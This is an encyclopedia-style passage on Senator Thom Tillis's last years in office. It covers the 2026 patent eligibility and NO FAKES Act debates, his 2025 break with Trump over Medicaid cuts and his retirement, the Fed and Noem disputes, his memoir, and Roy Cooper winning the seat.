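The full Judiciary Committee held a hearing on patent eligibility on July 14, 2026. The hearing gave PERA its largest platform yet, according to Robertson (2026) in *Human gene patent eligibility scrutinized at US Senate hearing*. Andrei Iancu, a former Patent Office director and a co-chair of C4IP, testified that the courts had excluded whole fields from the patent system. He said his 2019 guidance had made examiners' decisions more consistent but could only summarize the case law, which Congress alone could change.

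John Lee of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, answered that the law was already predictable. He cited a study finding that the Federal Circuit had upheld 85 percent of the eligibility decisions it reviewed since *Alice*, and said the Patent Office had issued 50,000 AI patents in the past year. Coons replied that the decisions had been "consistently bad", as IPWatchdog's *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* reported. The 85 percent figure suggests that lower courts can apply the test, but it is weak evidence that an inventor can predict the result years earlier, when deciding whether to pay for the research, and no evidence that the test is a good one.

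The most damaging testimony came from Debra Leonard, a pathologist who spoke for the association that had won the *Myriad* case. She said that before that ruling, patent owners had forced her laboratory to stop offering four genetic tests, and the price of two others had gone up sharply. PERA's sponsors say they want to write *Myriad* into law, and the 2025 version excludes "an unmodified human gene" from patenting. But a gene would no longer count as unmodified once someone had purified or enriched it, or used it in a useful invention. In her written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2026), Leonard pointed out that every genetic test purifies DNA and usually makes many copies of it. The sponsors had removed the word "isolated" from this passage to meet such complaints, but she wrote that isolating and purifying are essentially the same to a scientist.

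Sue Peschin, who leads the Alliance for Aging Research and supports the bill, disagreed, writing in *Questions for the Record* (Peschin, 2026) that PERA would not make naturally occurring human genes eligible. The sponsors intend this, but courts would have to apply the words of the law, and on those Leonard seems to be right. Blaylock (2025) had made the same objection as Leonard after a subcommittee hearing the previous October. The danger is smaller for genes that scientists already know, because an invention must also be new, than for genetic variants, germs and other signs of disease that nobody has discovered yet.

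Leonard also warned about costs. Myriad Genetics charged about $4,000 to test two genes linked to breast cancer while it held the patents. Five laboratories announced competing tests on the day of the ruling, and patients can now get tests covering dozens of genes for a few hundred dollars. Cheaper DNA sequencing must explain some of that drop, but the patents had clearly kept competitors out. For a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, the patent's licensee charged $195 when Leonard's laboratory charged $100.50. Peschin replied that the inventor of a test had spent time and money on it and should be able to charge laboratories for a license.

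It is harder to tell whether the current rules have held back new tests. C4IP listed research that companies had abandoned for lack of patent protection, including work on lupus and schizophrenia. Leonard cited figures showing that investment in testing companies had risen since 2013 and that the number of genetic tests on the market grew by more than 180 percent from 2016 to 2022. These accounts are compatible, since a growing industry may still drop its riskiest projects.

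Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, turned the hearing to drug prices until Tillis cut him off for straying from the topic. Iancu answered that the cost of a drug nobody invents is "basically infinite". The bill would probably change less for drugs than for tests, because most new drugs are man-made compounds or proteins that companies can already patent. Even so, several senators appeared to have reservations about health care costs, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*.

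Tillis asked Leonard to send him language that would protect *Myriad* to her satisfaction, and urged the other groups to help improve the bill. Some senators suggested an exception for research, but Leonard said that would not help, because patent owners had stopped her from testing patients but never from doing research. In written questions after the hearing, Tillis asked whether she agreed that the law needed reform, and she answered "No."

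PERA was still pending on November 19, when Crane (2026) discussed it in *PERA*, and no committee vote had been reported by early December. In a speech on November 6, Coke Morgan Stewart, a former acting director of the Patent Office, had urged Congress to set lasting rules on eligibility. Stewart (2026) warned in *IP at a Crossroads* that a future director could undo whatever the office did on its own.

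### The NO FAKES Act

Tillis had a supporting role in the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn and Coons led. The three of them and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, published a discussion draft in October 2023, a few months after a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd spread online. They introduced bills in 2024 and 2025 that did not pass, and a revised one, S. 4591, on May 20, 2026. Manatt wrote in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) that new supporters in media and technology might give this version the best chance so far.

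Tillis's reasons seem to have been mainly economic. In a statement on becoming chair again, he said that Congress must "keep a close eye on artificial intelligence" and that dependable rights encourage people to create content that employs many Americans (Office of Senator Thom Tillis, *Tillis to Chair Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property*, 2025). Coons spoke more about personal dignity, and Blackburn about scams and Tennessee's musicians.

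The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. People could license the right and leave it to their heirs. It would end no later than 70 years after death, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (Manfredi, 2026). People could sue anyone who distributed a replica without permission, or who offered a product designed mainly to make such replicas. The bill has exemptions for news, documentaries and parody, among other uses.

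Online platforms would have to take down unauthorized replicas when the person shown complained. S&P Global (2026) reported that a platform would be liable if it hosted a replica knowing the person had not consented. A platform that made no good-faith effort to remove such material could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Users who thought a platform had removed their work by mistake could file a counter-notice.

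The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026, after limiting liability for replicas that resemble an unknown person by coincidence. Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla still had concerns, mostly about free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had opposed the bill before the vote. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) called the bill another layer of internet censorship that missed the real privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material.

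The sponsors replied that they had written the exemptions and counter-notices to protect speech, and Coons called the bill a "real compromise". Those protections would help someone who ended up in court, but they would do less to change a platform's first decision, because it could lose a lot of money by leaving up a replica but very little by taking down a lawful parody. YouTube and TikTok supported the bill, so the largest platforms evidently found it acceptable. Padilla worried about smaller platforms, music streaming services and video game developers.

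On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. He had supported it in committee but now said it wasn't ready, and asked whether it might cover satire from The Onion or the AI images that Trump shares online. Blackburn said the bill posed no threat to free speech and targeted scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) traced the clash partly to a feud that began in 2025 over the AI moratorium, and to the failure of a broader AI package that Blackburn had hoped would include the bill. Coons complained that the senators had already done the hearings, the technical work and the committee vote, and called the bill the "most baked, ready-to-go" AI bill there was.

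Cruz offered to keep working on the text with Blackburn, but no floor vote had been reported by early December. The majority leader could still have scheduled one, or added the bill to a spending law as in 2020. Otherwise, the bill and PERA would both expire with the Congress on January 3, 2027, the day Tillis's term was due to end, and other senators would have to reintroduce them.

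## The 2025 decision not to run again and the last eighteen months

Tillis broke with President Trump over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill that extended the 2017 tax cuts and offset part of the cost by cutting Medicaid. He sat on the Finance Committee, which handled the Senate's tax and Medicaid provisions. He liked most of the bill, including a new work requirement for Medicaid, but objected to two changes in how states and hospitals pay for the program.

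### From the first vote to the last

On Saturday night, June 28, 2025, the Senate voted 51–49 to open debate on the bill. Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky were the only Republicans to vote no. Trump responded online that he might back a challenger to Tillis in the 2026 primary. On Sunday morning he called Tillis a "talker and complainer" and accused him of doing nothing for the victims of Hurricane Helene, which had flooded western North Carolina the year before.

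Early that afternoon, Tillis announced that he would not run again, and Trump called this "Great News!" in a post (Swenson, 2025, *Republican North Carolina Sen. Tillis won't seek reelection after opposing Trump's bill*). Tillis explained his vote in a floor speech that evening. ABC's Good Morning America reported that he had warned John Thune, the majority leader, the night before, and said he would never surprise his own party.

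The Senate passed the bill on Tuesday, July 1. Tillis, Paul and Susan Collins of Maine voted against it, and Vice President Vance broke the 50-50 tie. The House accepted the Senate's version two days later, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### The Medicaid objection

North Carolina adopted Medicaid expansion in 2023 and pays its 10 percent share of the cost with a provider tax on hospitals. For every $100 of care, hospitals pay about $10 through the tax, the federal government adds $90, and the $100 goes to the hospitals and doctors who treat the patients.

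In return for paying the tax, the hospitals also got the Healthcare Access and Stabilization Program (HASP), which the state set up alongside the expansion. HASP draws on more federal money to raise what hospitals earn for treating Medicaid patients. The extra payments are called state-directed payments because the state directs the insurers that run its Medicaid plans to make them.

Federal rules had in effect allowed provider taxes of up to 6 percent of a provider's patient revenue. The House version would have frozen the taxes at their current rates and let existing state-directed payments continue. The Senate text was harsher on states that had expanded Medicaid. It lowered their ceiling on most provider taxes, in steps, to 3.5 percent and cut their existing state-directed payments by ten percentage points a year until hospitals received no more than Medicare would pay. North Carolina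 therefore faced steeper cuts than if it had kept refusing to expand Medicaid, as it had when Tillis was Speaker.

Tillis said the change could end the expansion. The state's 2023 law stops coverage automatically if the federal share falls below 90 percent, and WFAE's *Senate megabill could kill NC's Medicaid expansion, prompting Tillis opposition* cited this provision as the reason people would lose their insurance. But the Senate bill did not change the 90 percent rate. Rick Scott of Florida had proposed lowering it for people who enrolled after 2030, but his amendment never got a vote. The more direct threat was to the state's 10 percent share. If the hospital tax could no longer cover it, legislators would have to find the money elsewhere in a tight budget or end the program.

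Tillis asked for separate estimates of the state's losses from the Republican legislature's staff, the Medicaid officials of Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, and the state hospital association, and told them not to consult one another. In the speech, which Georgetown CCF's *Truth to Power* quotes at length, he said that the best case was a loss of about $26 billion from lower provider taxes and smaller state-directed payments. A flyer he had given other Republican senators earlier put the loss at $38.9 billion over ten years, including nearly $10 billion in hospital receipts, according to a Punchbowl report quoted by the campaign group Accountable.US. By the final vote he was citing $32 billion, Black Belt News Network reported. The Senate had changed the text in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference, and $32 billion is consistent with a best case of $26 billion.

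The other number in the speech, 663,000 people, was everyone in North Carolina covered by the expansion. They would all lose Medicaid if the state ended the program, so the number was a worst case rather than a forecast. The hospital association also had a large stake in the answer, since it said the loss of HASP alone would cost North Carolina up to $6.5 billion, nearly $5 billion of it federal money. Still, Republican legislative staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from a Republican bill.

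By Tillis's account, administration officials first told him he didn't know what he was doing. After three attempts to discredit the estimates, they conceded that he was right but said North Carolina had "used the system" and would have to make it work. Ted Budd, the state's other Republican senator, publicly called provider taxes a "budgeting gimmick" that let states collect as much as nine federal dollars for each one of their own. He also objected that the federal government paid a larger share for expansion adults than for disabled people, children and single mothers, the groups he said Medicaid was meant to serve. Phil Berger, the state Senate leader, promised that the legislature would work through any problems. Republicans in the U.S. Senate also added a $50 billion fund for rural health care, to be shared among the states.

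Budd had a point about the tax, since the state's 10 percent comes largely from hospitals that get the money back with a federal match. But he was arguing about who should pay, which left unanswered Tillis's question about what would happen to patients if the federal money went away and the state could not replace it.

Tillis objected to less of the bill than his speech suggested. Semafor's *Tillis will not seek reelection amid tensions with Trump* (2025) reported him saying that he would have accepted the House version, which by his reckoning cut about $800 billion, and that the Senate's additional $200 billion was "not enough juice for the squeeze". Yet KFF, a health policy research organization, had projected that the House version would cost North Carolina $23 billion over ten years and leave 200,000 more residents uninsured, according to Georgetown CCF. Tillis thought the state could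 manage those cuts. He was probably right that a freeze on the taxes and payments hospitals already relied on would be easier to absorb than a reduction, but many people would have lost coverage either way.

Tillis returned to the Medicaid cuts on July 30, the program's sixtieth anniversary, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record. He warned that the cuts could become "the Republicans' ObamaCare" and said that fixing them would be worth the rest of his term even if he achieved nothing else. He also wanted a deal on the enhanced subsidies for private insurance under the 2010 health law, but they lapsed at the end of 2025. The 2025 law's reductions in provider taxes are set to start in October 2027, nine months after he leaves office, so his forecast for North Carolina has yet to be tested.

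### Why he left

Tillis's announcement mentioned neither Trump nor Medicaid. In the full text, published as Cardinal & Pine's *Thom Tillis' full statement on why he won't seek reelection*, he said that for the past year he had not been excited about another term, and that he would rather spend six years with his family than in "political theatre and partisan gridlock". He also complained that politicians willing to compromise were becoming an endangered species, and that voters who cheered independent thinking in the other party punished it in their own. He was partly describing himself, since his state party had censured him two years earlier.

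People close to him gave reporters a more political explanation. According to Swenson, Tillis was already leaning heavily toward retirement and had planned to announce his decision by September. He wanted to know whether the White House would let him campaign with some independence and whether Senate Republican leaders would fully protect him. When the leaders went ahead with the Medicaid cuts and Trump called for a challenger, he concluded that neither would. Announcing at once also made clear that he would not change his vote on the bill.

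His chances of reelection were poor by then. Semafor reported that Trump's attacks had made a primary very difficult to win, and that party leaders doubted he was still viable. An operative close to the leadership said many Republicans believed a Trump-backed candidate would win the primary cheaply and turn out more voters in November. People close to Tillis had also worried about how much he could raise if Trump turned on him.

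A month later, Tillis gave the Senate another reason, saying he had decided to retire partly to show that getting Medicaid policy right mattered more than his reelection.

These accounts mostly fit together. Tillis already wanted to go home, so he had much less reason to fight an expensive primary that he would probably lose, and the dispute over the bill settled the timing. His later explanation is more convincing for his vote than for his retirement. Trump had already hinted at a primary challenge, so Tillis knew the risk when he voted against opening debate, and he could still have run at that point.

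### The AI moratorium

A few hours before the final vote on July 1, Tillis cast the only vote to keep the AI moratorium in the bill. The House had passed the moratorium as a ten-year ban on state regulation of artificial intelligence. To meet the Senate's budget rules, supporters made it a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that they could also lose broadband subsidies.

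Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium, and companies including OpenAI and Google argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American firms. Cruz's side also said such a patchwork would make it harder for those firms to compete with China. Most Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did child safety groups, which pointed out that Congress had passed no rules to replace the state laws it would block.

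Marsha Blackburn first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists' voices. The exceptions would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said this would let companies challenge almost any state law. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed 99–1 after four in the morning, and even Cruz voted for it.

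Tillis does not appear to have given a public reason for his vote, which did not change the result. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter said the vote may have been a mistake.

He also failed to get his Tackling Predatory Litigation Funding Act into the bill. It would have taxed the profits of investors who pay for other people's lawsuits. IPWatchdog's *Moratorium on State AI Regulation Scrapped in Senate Version* (2025) reported that US Inventor, a group that campaigns for independent inventors, called the proposal's defeat a victory.

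### The Federal Reserve and Kristi Noem

Tillis had promised to use his remaining time to "call the balls and strikes", and his committee seats gave him the power to do it. He used that power most openly over the Federal Reserve. Trump had long complained that its chair, Jerome Powell, was too slow to lower interest rates. The Justice Department was investigating Powell over cost overruns in the renovation of the Fed's headquarters, and critics called the case an attempt to pressure him politically.

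Tillis said he would not vote to confirm a new Fed chair until the legal case involving Powell was settled. He served on the Banking Committee, where Republicans had a 13–11 majority, so his opposition could produce a tie, as it could have in the Judiciary Committee over Ed Martin. He did not object to Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, whom he had publicly praised, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

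The stand annoyed Trump, who insisted in an interview broadcast on April 15, 2026, that Tillis was "no longer a senator". Jacobson (2026), in *Thom Tillis is retiring, but he hasn't left the Senate yet*, rated this false and noted that Tillis had voted the day before.

By early June, Warsh was chair and Powell had decided to stay on the board as a governor (Williams, 2026, *Who really controls the Fed board?*). In September, the Fed's internal watchdog reported that it had found no illegal conduct in the renovations, although the Fed had not managed them effectively (Parks and Halaschak, 2026, *Federal Reserve watchdog finds no illegal conduct from Powell renovations*). The findings support Tillis's refusal to let the case hang over Powell's successor, but they came months after Warsh took over.

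Tillis was also one of the harshest Republican critics of Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, who ran Trump's immigration enforcement. When she appeared before the Judiciary Committee in March 2026, he attacked her leadership of the department. Trump announced her replacement within days. Other senators, including Republicans, had also criticized her, so it is hard to say how much Tillis's questioning contributed. In his memoir that fall, he called her "a dog murderer", a reference to her own account of shooting a young hunting dog.

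### The memoir

*How to Lose Friends and Antagonize Presidents* came out on October 6, 2026, four weeks before the midterm elections. Tillis criticized Trump's tariffs, immigration raids that he said were meant to sow disorder, and the war with Iran, which he had supported at first. He warned of a slide toward authoritarianism and predicted a "bloodbath" for Republicans in November. But he mostly blamed the people around Trump, and called Trump himself "an amazing political talent", according to the Associated Press story *Republican Sen. Tillis calls his vote for Hegseth the 'biggest regret of my career'* (WGAU, 2026).

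In the book, Tillis's main regret is his vote for Pete Hegseth. He had delayed it late into the evening while he talked to Hegseth, people who had worked with Hegseth, and the White House. Hegseth denied all the accusations against him, which included heavy drinking and mistreatment of women. Tillis decided he could not corroborate the worst of them.

He also wrote that he should have stopped Robert F. Kennedy Jr. from becoming health secretary. His chance to do so came in the Finance Committee, which approved Kennedy by a single vote. The full Senate then confirmed Kennedy by 52 votes to 48, so a no vote from Tillis at that stage would not have changed the outcome.

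Tillis defended his choices by saying he had not wanted to be alone in blocking Trump's first nominees. He said Republicans like himself had gone along with the administration's early demands because they thought refusing would end their careers. He counted at least 30 Republican senators who had criticized the president's actions in private and then praised him on camera.

Two days after the book appeared, Kinzinger responded that Tillis had shown courage only once he had nothing to lose. He mocked a text message in which Tillis told Trump that he would have sworn at him and announced his retirement at once if Trump had ever directly threatened him with a primary. Kinzinger pointed out that this was roughly what had happened in June 2025, and said that retiring was hardly standing up to the president. Tillis may have been relying on the word "directly", because Trump had made the threat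 in a public post. Kinzinger himself left Congress without facing another primary after he voted to impeach Trump in 2021.

His best evidence was Tillis's vote in August 2026 to confirm Todd Blanche, Trump's former defense lawyer, as attorney general. The Senate confirmed Blanche by 50 votes to 49. Survivors of Jeffrey Epstein's sexual abuse had asked Tillis to vote no, because the release of government files had exposed their identities and they said Blanche had shown no remorse. The book also objects to an investigation of James Comey, the former FBI director, that Blanche had reopened. Tillis said on the talk show *The View* that Blanche's history as Trump's lawyer made him best placed to give the president honest advice.

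Tillis acknowledged in the book that some readers would think he had waited until he was leaving. The charge is fair for Hegseth and Kennedy, but he had opposed Martin and voted against opening debate on the budget bill before he announced his retirement. The Blanche vote doesn't fit Kinzinger's theory well either, because by then Tillis had no primary to fear and still voted with Trump. In the July 2025 speech on Medicaid, he said he still supported the president. He seems to have meant it, and to have opposed only particular policies and people.

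### Roy Cooper wins the seat

Republicans nominated Michael Whatley, a former chairman of the Republican National Committee whom Trump had picked for the race. The Democratic candidate was Roy Cooper, who had spent much of his time as governor pressing the legislature to expand Medicaid.

Cooper won on November 3, 2026. The Associated Press called the race that evening (Campbell, 2026, *Democrat Roy Cooper wins a North Carolina Senate seat*, NPR), and CBS News also projected his win (*Roy Cooper wins North Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026). The call came soon after the polls closed (Billman, 2026, *Roy Cooper Wins U.S. Senate Race*). Cooper was the first Democrat the state had elected to the Senate since Kay Hagan in 2008.

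Republicans lost the seat to Cooper, though some in the party had thought in June 2025 that a candidate loyal to Trump would have a better chance of holding it than Tillis. Semafor had suggested at the time that Tillis might be stronger in a general election if he could get through the primary. Nobody can know whether he would have beaten Cooper, a popular former governor, in a year when Tillis expected his party to lose badly. Cooper was due to take the seat on January 3, 2027.
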